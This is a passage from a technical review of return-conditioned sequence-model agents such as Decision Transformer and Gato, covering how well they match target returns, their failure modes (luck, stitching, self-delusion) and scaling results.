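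In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) gave their agent demonstrations of 2,500 steps. These raised scores by an average of 4.1% on its 209 training tasks, where it already did well without a prompt. On unfamiliar tasks, the agent reached more than 75% of the demonstrator's performance in four of ten domains. The agent differs from Gato in context length, and it also receives rewards and trains on contexts of mixed quality. By 2026, demonstrations were an established way to specify a robot's task, and some systems accepted videos of people.

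### Demonstrations compared with target returns

Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer both start from recordings of agents at many stages of learning. They differ in how they handle weak episodes and in what the user can change after training.

| | Gato | Multi-Game Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings it needs | Near-expert episodes for every task | Mixed play that includes good episodes |
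| Use of rewards | Selecting episodes before training | Calculating the return at every step |
| Weak episodes | Discarded | Kept as examples of low returns |
| Input when it acts | A demonstration, if available | A target return based on its own predictions |
| What the user can vary | The task | The level of play |

Gato does not strictly need expert demonstrations when it acts, although Lee and colleagues describe it as requiring them. It trains mostly without prompts, and the diagram in Reed and colleagues' announcement marks the prompt as optional. But a demonstration is the only built-in way for a user to clarify an ambiguous control task. This is a practical limit, because someone must already have performed the task successfully. With a return-conditioned agent, a user can request a high return without having an example of it, although the network must still have learned how to achieve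 it.

A target return cannot specify which of two tasks to do if both can yield the same return. For example, stacking red on blue and stacking blue on red could both give a reward of 1. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer avoids this problem because each Atari game looks different and has one scoring rule.

A model trained on filtered data can still be given a target return. Omori and colleagues also trained a Decision Transformer on only the best episodes of their robot tasks. It succeeded 91% of the time on two tasks with a simulated arm, compared with 89% for plain cloning of the same episodes. On simulated walking and running, it scored slightly lower than cloning. A target return therefore adds little once a filter has removed the poor episodes, at least on tasks that give all their reward at the end.

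A network can also take a demonstration and a target return together. In *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2022) gave a Decision Transformer both and tested it on five groups of simulated control tasks. The demonstrations were at most 15 steps long. Removing the demonstration lowered scores in every group. Removing the target return made little difference in four groups, where the demonstration already contained the information the agent needed, but lowered scores in the fifth, where a robot arm had to reach for numbers on a keypad.

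Demonstrations may also set the level of play. Xu and colleagues varied the quality of the prompts for a simulated running animal. When they trained the network on expert data, the animal ran well with expert or medium-quality prompts and poorly with prompts from random behaviour. When they trained it on random behaviour, better prompts did not help, presumably because the network had no good running to imitate. The experiment used only two training runs per condition. The demonstrations also included returns, so the network may have responded to the returns as well as to the quality of the movements.

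A Gato user can change the task by changing the prompt, but has no comparable way to ask for a beginner's performance. Gato's demonstrations contain no returns, and its filter removes from the training data most of the poor play that a weak demonstration could elicit.

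## Does the agent deliver the score it is asked for?

An agent can score higher when given a higher target return without matching that target. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an agent moved through a simulated maze and earned more reward the closer it stayed to a goal. With targets of 10, 40 and 80, it collected 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. This control is good enough for a user who wants the best possible play, but not for one who wants a weak opponent for a beginner.

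A correlation, such as the 0.98 that Srivastava and colleagues reported for their landing agent, measures how consistently the agent's score rises with the requested score, but not whether the two match. An agent that always scored twice the requested amount would have a correlation of 1.

Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range for their single-game Atari agents and for simulated walking and running robots. In every task, the obtained return rose with the requested one. The two were almost equal in Pong and in two of the robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, the agent could exceed the best episode in its recordings when the target was set above that episode's return. They concluded that the Decision Transformer can sometimes extrapolate.

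Later measurements are less favorable. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) chose seven evenly spaced targets for each task, from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of the returns in the recordings. They rescaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest was 100, then averaged the gap between target and score. A policy that ignored its target and always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6.

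The Decision Transformer's error in HalfCheetah was 7.2 when it learned from everything an agent did while training to a mediocre level, the kind of data Chen and colleagues had used. The error was 36.9 when it learned from recordings of a single mediocre policy. Such recordings contain a narrow range of returns, so the network has little variation to learn from, and a small miss counts as a large error. In Atari, the errors were 20.4 in Pong, 21.8 in Breakout, 42.5 in Seaquest and 184.1 in Qbert. An average error above 100 means the agent often scored far above the highest target. The Qbert figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 137 over three training runs.

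### Why a network can neglect its target

The weights that a transformer gives to earlier tokens add up to 1, so giving more weight to some tokens leaves less for the others. Tanaka and colleagues examined these weights in a Decision Transformer that controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and found that most of the weight went to the states and very little to the returns.

The robot's behaviour fitted this explanation. The remaining target should reach zero at the end of a well-controlled episode, but it fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero, whatever the starting target. The robot kept earning reward at the same pace after collecting the requested amount.

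Using the return does little to reduce a network's training loss if its other inputs already show how skilled the recorded player was. Chen and colleagues suggested that a longer history helps because it provides this kind of information, letting the network identify which policy produced the actions.

Tanaka and colleagues changed the architecture so that the network cannot easily neglect the returns. One new component attends only to the sequence of returns. A second uses the return at each step to rescale and shift the network's internal representation x of the state or action:

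x′ = (1 + γ) · x + β

A small network computes γ and β from the return. This resembles the remedy that the 2019 teams had found.

Across 12 sets of robot recordings, the new model cut the average error from 19.5 to 10.8. In Qbert it cut the error from 184.1 to 40.7, which is still worse than always scoring in the middle of the range. Tanaka and colleagues also removed the model's two components one at a time in four robot tasks. Removing either component made the results worse in all four, and removing the component that rescales the signals made them worse by more.

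### Asking for more than the data contain

A network that responds strongly to its target can fail badly when the target is unrealistic. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, the plain two-layer network of Emmons and colleagues, by asking both for an expert's return, which most of the recordings did not contain. RvS often followed the target up to about the best return in its data, then got worse as the target rose. On one set of HalfCheetah recordings, RvS scored −0.4 and the Decision Transformer scored 34.5, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert 100.

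Nguyen and colleagues attributed the difference to the transformer's ability to ignore a return token. To test this, they merged each return with the state into a single token, so that the network could no longer ignore the return. The modified Decision Transformer followed its target closely, but its score dropped quickly once the target left the range of the data. Ignoring the return therefore makes the original Decision Transformer hard to control, but it also keeps the score from dropping when the target is outside that range.

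Their remedy has two parts. The first is to train more often on high-return episodes. The second takes the top 5% of episodes, relabels their returns to match or exceed the best in the data, and trains the network to predict the original actions. This teaches the network to respond to an impossible target with the best behaviour in its data. Averaged over nine datasets, the full remedy raised the score of RvS from 64.6 to 76.5, or 18%, and the first part alone raised the Decision Transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9, or 8%. The agents became more reliable but still did not achieve the expert return set as their target.

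Capping the target at the best recorded return is simpler, but no single cap suited all the tasks. RvS did best with a target of 80% of the maximum on one of three walking datasets, and with the maximum itself on the other two. Very high targets can also favour luck over reliable choices, according to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026).

The range of targets also matters when comparing studies. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested Tanaka and colleagues' model with targets up to expert level. In HalfCheetah, when the model was trained on recordings of an agent still learning, they measured an error of 50 points. Tanaka and colleagues had measured 1.8 with targets from within the data. The two error measures differ too little to explain this gap. A policy that ignored the target and always scored 40, about the best this model achieves on these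 recordings, would have an error of about 31 in Yang and Zhang's test. The model must therefore have scored far below 40 for some high targets. Like the modified Decision Transformer, it seems to follow targets closely within the range of the data and miss badly beyond it.

### One return scale for many games

Someone setting the target for a single game can look up the best recorded score. Expert action inference instead favours high returns on a scale that all the games share, which goes up to 100. But a return of 80 may be ordinary in one game and never occur in another. In Freeway, for example, the player earns one point each time they cross the road, and the trained agent averages about 30.

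Tatematsu and Wachi found that the network's predicted returns, which are meant to rule out impossible targets, do so unreliably. The predictions differed greatly from the returns in the recordings, and in Breakout they tended to be too low. In two games for which Tatematsu and Wachi plotted the targets at the start of an episode, the method could sample returns of 60 to 100, although the recordings contained none that high.

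Their Multi-Game Target Return Optimizer corrects both parts of the calculation without retraining the network. It first replaces the assumption that expertise rises exponentially with the return. For each game, they labelled the last 10% of episodes in a DQN agent's training run as expert play, and then counted:

P(expert | R) ∝ expert episodes with return R / all episodes with return R

If 60 of 100 recorded episodes with a return of 50 were expert, the ratio would be 0.6. The curve of this ratio against return differs between games. In Time Pilot it rises roughly exponentially but stops at a return much lower than 100, while in Amidar it looks more like a bell curve.

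The second correction mixes the network's prediction with the distribution of returns in that game's recordings:

log P(R | expert, history) = log P(expert | R) + (1/α) · log P_network(R | history) + (1 − 1/α) · log P_data(R) + constant

α is 1 plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's average prediction over the first 20 steps is from the recorded distribution. If the two agree, the divergence is 0, α is 1, and the program uses the network's prediction alone. If the divergence is 3, α is 4, and the network's prediction gets a quarter of the weight. The pseudocode uses whole-episode returns throughout, even late in a game when less reward remains, which is a weakness.

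Tatematsu and Wachi applied this to the published 200-million-parameter network and played 39 games 50 times each. The interquartile mean rose from 135% to 173% of the human score. Scores rose by more than 10% in fourteen games and fell by more than 10% in four. Krull had the clearest gain, from 102% to 635% of the human score, while Frostbite dropped from 50% to 19%. Some of the improvements are very small in absolute terms, such as Zaxxon's rise from 2.2% to 3.0%.

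| Method for choosing targets | Interquartile mean | Krull | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original expert action inference | 1.35 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| Expert estimate from the data only | 1.61 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Corrected return prediction only | 1.37 | 6.38 | 0.34 |
| Both | 1.73 | 6.35 | 0.19 |

The expert estimate produced most of the overall gain, but the improvement on Krull came from the corrected prediction, and performance on Frostbite got worse under both changes. All these results come from one trained network, so they isolate the effect of the targets well. They show that a poor choice of target had kept the network from playing as well as it could. Tatematsu and Wachi measured only how well the agent played, so we can't tell from these results whether it collects the return it samples.

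### Checking actions against the request

Newer methods also estimate the return an action will bring and use this estimate to keep the policy close to its target. While the agent acts, Pei and colleagues' program samples many targets near the requested return, generates a candidate action for each, and chooses the one whose estimated return is closest to the request. If the best candidate misses the target by ρ and the estimates are wrong by at most ε, the chosen action misses by at most ρ + 2ε. Generating more candidates reduces ρ, but reducing ε requires better estimates.

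Pei and colleagues tested this on walking and hopping robots after removing the best episodes from the recordings. Their method's scores followed the targets more closely than the Decision Transformer's did, including for targets near or above the best remaining episode's score. In a separate test on three sets of mediocre recordings, removing the value check raised the average error from 12.0 to 28.6 in the walking task, but only from 10.4 to 12.9 in the hopping task. With three training runs each, the smaller difference could be due to chance.

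Yang and Zhang use the value estimate during training instead. They raise or lower the target slightly and penalise the network if a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value. The penalty enforces only this ordering, but the match between requested and achieved scores improved as well. They measured the match as the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. The table averages their results over nine sets of robot recordings. QT and QCS are earlier methods that push the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated value.

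| Method | Score with a high target | Error across all targets |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Yang and Zhang's method | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS beat the Decision Transformer at high targets but were much worse at matching targets across the full range, because they tend to perform well whatever the target. A high score is therefore no evidence that an agent can deliver the score it is asked for. Yang and Zhang's results suggest that one agent can both score highly and match its targets, although they tested it only on simulated robots with low-dimensional inputs, not on games played from images.

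### Measuring what a target does

Wang (2026) argues in *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* that a change in behaviour is not enough to show that a target works. Wang trained a Decision Transformer to predict the genre of the next film in a person's viewing history, with the sum of the next 20 ratings as the return. Raising the target at all 20 steps of the history increased the share of crime films by 23.6 percentage points. Raising it only at the current step, which is closer to what a real system could do, increased the share by 1.8 points and the average rating of the correctly predicted films from 3.558 to 3.562 stars. In a dataset of anime ratings, the target had almost no effect.

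Wang proposes four checks: changing only the current target, comparing the model with one that receives no returns, comparing it with one trained on shuffled returns, and measuring the reward itself. The film data allowed only an indirect version of the last check, since nobody watched the new recommendations. Measuring the reward directly is easy for a game-playing agent, because anyone can run the agent at each target and record the score.

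Most evaluations test this only at the top of the range. Yang and Zhang describe a very high target as the standard test for these models, and Tatematsu and Wachi leave medium-level play to future work, although they expect it to need only minor changes. Success at high targets is weak evidence of how well an agent matches lower ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a low target may lead the agent to imitate mediocre episodes, which is a fault if the user wants the best play but is suitable for a beginner's opponent. Low targets can also be harder to match, because there are many ways to play badly. In Yang and Zhang's experiments, value estimates that stayed close to the recorded behaviour gave weak and noisy guidance at low returns, where most of the added error appeared.

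## When does conditioning on success pick the wrong action?

A network can learn its recordings perfectly and still choose badly when a user asks for success. It estimates which action the recorded agents tended to take before a given result, whereas the user needs the action that makes the result likely. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what a return-conditioned policy learns from unlimited data:

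π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is the policy that produced the recordings, s is the situation, a is an action and g is the target return. The formula multiplies how often the recorded agents took an action by how often the target return followed it. A larger network trained on the same data only approximates this formula more closely, so it also reproduces any mistakes the formula contains.

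### Luck

Suppose a safe action always pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recorded episode with a return of 10 began with the gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles. It earns 1 on average, while the safe action would earn 5. The losing gambles serve only as examples of how to get 0, so they don't make the policy less likely to gamble when it is conditioned on 10.

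Asking for 5 would solve this problem, but in some tasks no target works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions that each give a reward of 1 (a win) or 0. Say the good action wins 90% of the time, but the recorded agents chose it only 10% of the time. The bad action wins 10% of the time, and they chose it 90% of the time. Both actions then produce the same number of wins in the data, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. With a target of 1, the policy chooses each action half the time and wins 50% of its episodes, when it could win 90%. It does even worse with a target of 0, the only other option.

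Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested Decision Transformers on tasks with a large element of chance. In their gambling task, a safe action always pays 1, while one of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. A policy that imitates episodes with a return of 1 takes this gamble a third of the time, so its average return is (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17. Recording more episodes does not change these proportions. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, a Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000.

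Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy can reliably achieve a target only if reaching that target reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. A return of 10 in the first example does not meet this condition, because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. It first trains a network to sort the episodes into groups, favouring groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalising those that help a second network predict what the environment will do next. The groups therefore tend to reflect what the agent did rather than how lucky it was. ESPER then calculates each group's average return and trains a Decision Transformer with these averages as targets. In the first example, the gambles would ideally form a group with an average of 1 and the safe actions a group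 with an average of 5, so a user who asks for the highest average gets the safe action.

The table shows the best average score each method reached, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-learning is the value-based method from earlier sections.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
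| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain, because the paper's text gives it as no more than 0.2. Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem. Conservative Q-learning solves the gambling task without a special remedy because it estimates each action's average reward, including losses. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) continues work on such remedies by relabeling recorded episodes so that a Decision Transformer handles chance better in competitive games.

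Paster and colleagues describe Atari games as nearly deterministic, which helps explain why luck did not prevent the Multi-Game Decision Transformer from playing well. The model's bias toward high but plausible returns protects it only partly from luck. If the recorded agents chose the safe action and the gamble equally often, then with payoffs of 5 and 10, expert action inference would gamble about 43% of the time, ignoring its cut-off for unlikely options. With payoffs of 50 and 100, it would gamble about 87% of the time, because the bonus for high returns has a much stronger effect.

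### Stitching

Return-conditioning can also fail in a deterministic task, because the best route may combine parts of different episodes that never occurred together in one episode. Combining them is called stitching.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a small example with two groups of recordings. In one group, agents start at point A. Half of them go to a junction and take the wrong turn, and all of them earn 0. In the other group, agents start at point B, take the right turn at the junction and earn 1. An agent at A should go to the junction and take the right turn. The recordings contain both parts of this route, but never in the same episode, so a policy asked for a return of 1 from A has no example to follow. If the user asks for 0, the policy reaches the junction half the time and then takes the wrong turn.

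A method that estimates values can work backwards. It learns that the right turn at the junction earns 1, so going from A to the junction must also be worth 1.

A long context can make the problem worse. Even if the user raised the target to 1 at the junction, a Decision Transformer would still have the start of the episode in its context, and no recorded agent that started at A took the right turn. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer chooses a new target at every step and keeps only four steps in its context, so it might take the right turn once it reached the junction. But every recorded return from A is 0, so its choice of target would not steer it toward the junction.

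Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioning comes close to the best policy under three conditions:

1. **Return coverage.** From every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes achieve the target return.
2. **Near-determinism.** At every step, the chance that the reward or next situation differs from its usual value is at most ε.
3. **Consistency.** The target falls by exactly the reward received after each step.

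For episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the policy's average shortfall is then limited:

average target − average return achieved ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

The policy is optimal if nothing is random (ε = 0), some episodes reach the target (α > 0), and the target is the best achievable return. The example with points A and B does not meet these conditions, because α is 0 for the best return from A.

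The guarantee weakens quickly when good episodes are rare. In a 10-step episode with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a surprise at each step, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points if 10% of episodes reach the target. If only 1% reach it, the limit rises to 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because the maximum return is 10.

These results assume unlimited data. With finite data, good episodes may be too rare to appear, even in a deterministic task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task of H steps in which a useful target occurs at most about once in 10^(H/2) episodes, or once in ten billion when H is 20. A value-based method needs recordings of the individual steps, but not of a whole good episode.

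A further experiment tested whether neural networks could overcome the problem by generalising. In a simulated room with a wall, some recorded agents left the starting area and moved upwards, while others started elsewhere and reached the goal. RvS, which has no memory of earlier steps, did almost as well as value-based methods, but the Decision Transformer failed completely. Adding recordings of agents that left the starting area in the wrong direction made RvS fail too. It had apparently succeeded earlier by following the most common route until it reached a place where the target was useful. One of the value-based methods also struggled with these recordings added.

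On standard benchmarks, value-based methods outperformed return-conditioning on most datasets, especially in mazes that required stitching. Return-conditioning did better on a task with only 25 human demonstrations, where the data were good but covered few situations. This pattern fits the results on early Atari recordings, where scaled Q-learning scored far higher than the Multi-Game Decision Transformer.

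Chen and colleagues' shortest-path experiment seems consistent with these findings, even though some of its routes did not appear in the data. Random walks probably reached the goal from many different nodes, and the procedure chose a new return at every node, so it had useful examples throughout the route.

Stitching remains a problem for these models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it "the central limitation" of the approach and covers variants designed to overcome it. Adding a second target makes good coverage harder. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar bound for agents that receive both a target return and a target cost, such as a limit on dangerous events. Here α is the share of episodes that match both targets. If safe, high-scoring episodes are rare, the agent may exceed its safety limit.

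### Self-delusion

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert trader with private information about whether a share price will rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. Recordings of the trader contain the trades and profits but not the private information.

A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that a profit follows every trade. When the model trades by itself, it has no private information, so it buys or sells at random and profits only half the time. But it still predicts a profit every time, because a purchase in the recordings always meant that the price was about to rise. The model treats its own purchase as evidence of what the expert knew, which is the same self-delusion that can affect Gato without a prompt.

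Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the error with a distinction from the mathematics of cause and effect. If rises and falls are equally likely, then:

P(rise | buy) = 1

P(rise | do(buy)) = 1/2

The upper line applies when someone observes the expert buying. The "do" in the lower line means the model chose the action itself, without the expert's information, so the action provides no evidence about the price. An ordinary sequence model uses the upper calculation in both cases.

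The error can persist even when the model receives feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model chooses machine 3 and wins nothing. This should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and the expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best. The probability therefore rises to 33%.

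A model that made this error settled on the wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs, choosing the same wrong machine 19 times in one of them. A model that treated its actions as its own choices ended up favouring the best machine in all three runs.

A target return can also mislead a model. In recordings of a card game, for example, players who won by a large margin often faced opponents with weak cards. A policy asked for a large win may therefore play as if its opponents had weak cards, although the user's request contains no information about those cards.

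The problem is smaller when the agent's observations reveal the hidden information, as an Atari screen does. In ambiguous tasks, such as some of Gato's Meta-World tasks, a prompt can reveal it instead. The demonstrations that Reed and colleagues used are evidence of the task because they come from an agent trained on it. Once the prompt has identified the task, Gato's own first movements have little influence on which task it infers.

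A prompt does not help if the hidden information changes between episodes. For example, a demonstration of yesterday's successful trade does not show whether today's price will rise.

Ortega and colleagues propose a more general remedy called counterfactual teaching. The model acts during training, and an expert who knows the hidden information says what they would have done at each point. The model learns to predict the expert's choices in situations its own actions have produced, so it learns that those actions are not evidence about the hidden information. The expert must be able to respond during training, because no number of recordings is enough unless the designers add assumptions about what the expert knew.

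### Predictor-policy incoherence

A model can also choose badly because the data mix strong and weak players. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. A player who starts with a heart has a 50% chance of winning, whatever comes next. All other sequences lose.

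Suppose the recorded players chose every card at random. Of those who began with a diamond, only a quarter went on to play two more, so they won 25% of the time. Those who began with a heart won 50% of the time. The share of winners who began with a diamond is therefore:

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

A model asked to win plays a diamond first only a third of the time. When it does, it always plays two more diamonds, because every recorded winner who began with a diamond did the same. It therefore always wins after starting with a diamond, but it chooses its first card as if it would later play as poorly as the players in the data. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

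This mistake lowers the model's success rate only because a heart sometimes wins by chance. If a heart always lost, every winner would have played three diamonds, and a model asked to win would do the same. ESPER could in principle also solve the problem by putting the episodes with three diamonds in a group with an average score of 1.

Another remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins and retrain it on them. A diamond start now always wins and a heart start wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

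| Rounds of retraining | Starts with a diamond | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 4 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy under certain assumptions. The task must have a fixed starting situation, a limited number of steps, and finitely many situations and actions. The only reward is success or failure at the end, and it depends on the final situation and action. The initial policy must give every action some chance in every situation. Each round then replaces the policy with its own behaviour in successful episodes:

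π_{k+1}(a | s) = P(a | s, success), when the agent follows π_k

For a task with a single choice, this has a simple solution:

π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) · P(success | a)^k

If one action succeeds twice as often as another, its probability relative to the other doubles in every round. In longer tasks, the last choices improve first, and the earlier choices then adjust to the better play that follows them. The theorem assumes that the model learns each new policy exactly, without errors from limited data or an imperfect network.

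### Retraining in practice

Douglas and colleagues trained a small Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then conditioned it on winning against a random opponent. They retrained it twice, using 10,000 games of its own play. Counting a draw as half a win, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had always moved first in the retraining games. However, their measure of incoherence when moving first fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This does not contradict the theorem, which only guarantees that incoherence disappears in the long run. But the experiment does not show that less incoherence caused the better play.

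The self-delusion experiment used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of its secret code were always the same, while the other five varied and were known only to the expert players in the recordings. A transformer trained on these recordings predicted with far too much confidence that its own moves would open the lock. Retraining it on its own games, with failures labelled as such, reduced the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time, so the expert recordings were still the main source of skill.

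Retraining a model on its own games corrects self-delusion because its actions in them do not depend on the hidden information. The price rises after only half of its purchases, so the model learns that buying doesn't guarantee a profit. This works only if the games include real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text is simply added to its training data, retraining will reinforce its delusions.

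Retraining can also correct for luck if success is defined appropriately. In the earlier example with two actions that pay 1 or 0, the good action's share rises from 50% to 90% after one round and about 99% after two. But in the first gambling example, retraining does not help if success means earning exactly 10, because only the gamble can earn 10.

The choice of episodes for retraining also matters. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) studies a method that keeps every episode and relabels it with the goal it reached. In its example, the agent receives two goals equally often and has one matching action for each. Each action reaches its matching goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40%. The best policy always chooses the action that matches the goal it was given, and succeeds 60% of the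 time.

Even if the agent starts with this policy, 40% of the episodes that reach a given goal do so by accident, through the action meant for the other goal. After relabelling, these accidents count as good examples. The retrained agent therefore chooses the matching action only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Further rounds of relabelling and retraining do not change this rate.

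*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) explains when retraining avoids this problem. If the agent learns only from episodes that reached the goal it was given, the method becomes reward-weighted regression, an older algorithm that converges to the best policy. In the example, the odds of choosing the matching action then grow by half each round. However, the agent discards many episodes and learns more slowly.

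Their paper also extends the theory to repeated retraining on all episodes. This process reaches an optimal policy in deterministic environments, and a near-optimal one after any fixed number of rounds if there is very little randomness. For unlimited rounds, they prove near-optimal results in two special cases, and more generally if the agent always continues to explore at random some of the time. With more randomness, a tiny change in the odds can greatly change the agent's success rate. The proofs assume finite environments and unlimited data, so they do not guarantee that a neural network will do as well.

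The same paper shows that favouring high-return episodes during retraining can help or hurt. It helps when an episode can only succeed or fail, because the data fill up with successes and the method again becomes reward-weighted regression. It can hurt when high returns are rare and attempts to reach them often end badly, since the agent may neglect a moderate return it could achieve reliably.

Language models are now trained heavily on their own outputs. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that such models implicitly recognise text they have generated and become less random when continuing it. This suggests that they have the information to distinguish their own words from outside evidence, which they need to do to avoid self-delusion. But the finding does not show that they discount their own words as evidence, because less randomness could also make them stick more firmly to an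 early guess.

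## Do these agents improve with more parameters and more data?

A larger network cannot remove the errors caused by luck and missing routes, but it may play better by recognising more situations and predicting the recorded actions more accurately. In language models, prediction error falls steadily as networks grow from a few million parameters to hundreds of billions. Both 2022 teams looked for a similar trend in agents, measuring how well the agents acted because a lower prediction error does not guarantee a higher score.

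### The two curves from 2022

Lee and colleagues trained three versions of the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, with 10 million, 40 million and 200 million parameters. They trained each for about 20 passes over recordings of 41 games, which took one, two and eight days respectively on the same 64 chips. Each version then played 16 episodes of every game.

The interquartile mean rose with each increase in model size, reaching 95% of the human score at 40 million parameters and 126% at 200 million. The largest model had five times the parameters of the middle one and trained for four times as long, and it scored about a third higher. The team chose the training settings on the middle model and reused them for the largest, which might have done better with its own settings.

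Three points can show that a curve rises, but they give little information about its shape. Only the middle network was trained more than once, and its scores varied so little between runs that chance is unlikely to explain a 31-point gap. The median improved much less, from 79% to about 85% (calculated from the largest network's raw scores), and the middle network's median varied by 6 points between runs. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on the choice of average.

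The effect of adding parameters also varies between games. In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, moving from 40 to 200 million parameters raised the raw score from 160 to 291 in Breakout and from 4,575 to 14,706 in Asterix, but lowered it from 1,704 to 102 in Amidar.

Reed and colleagues trained Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. They expressed each score as a percentage of the expert's, averaged the tasks within each domain, and then averaged the domains, so the 254 tasks in a 3D maze world count as much in total as the single task in the puzzle game Sokoban. After the same amount of training, larger networks scored clearly higher. This result comes from three model sizes, with one training curve for each.

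Neither experiment varied the amount of recorded data. Gato's curves plot scores against tokens processed, which measures training length. A full run processes about 0.5 trillion tokens, a third of the number in the control recordings.

How much extra parameters help depends heavily on the quality of the data. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* also lists scores for Multi-Game Decision Transformers trained on only the early, weaker recordings. The 40-million-parameter and 200-million-parameter networks each did better in 20 of the 40 games, so the fivefold increase in size brought no clear benefit when there were few good episodes to learn from.

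### Can value-based learning scale too?

Lee and colleagues also trained conservative Q-learning at four sizes, from about 5 to 120 million parameters, and found no improvement with size. They argued that such methods become less stable as networks grow. The training target for an action's value is the reward plus the network's own estimate of later rewards, so errors can spread from one estimate to another.

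Six months later, *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* reported that value-based learning does improve with size if the network and training are suitable. Its method, scaled Q-learning, keeps the basic loss of conservative Q-learning:

loss = α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + value error

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the recorded action a in situation s, and the sum covers all possible actions a′. The value error measures how far the estimate is from its training target. The term in brackets lowers the values of other actions relative to the recorded one, which makes the method more cautious. Its strength is set by α, and the main experiments used α = 0.05.

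The most important change was to the network. Scaled Q-learning replaced the convolutional design that Lee and colleagues had used, called Impala, with ResNets, which are image-recognition networks in which each block adds a correction to its input. It also multiplies the image features by learned weights for each screen position, which helps preserve information about where objects are. Without these weights, the interquartile mean fell from 114.1% to 68.9%.

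The second ingredient is having the network assign probabilities to 51 possible values between −20 and 20, instead of predicting one number and minimising its squared error. Squared error can give too much weight to games with larger values. A 10% error is 1 when the true value is 10 and 0.1 when it is 1, so after squaring, the first error counts 100 times as much. Switching from squared error to this method raised the median score of a 101-layer ResNet from 59.5% to 98.9%.

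The network also rescales its internal representation of each screen to a fixed length, which makes training more stable. In a smaller test on six games, the rescaling raised the median from 80.4% to 98.0% for the same type of ResNet.

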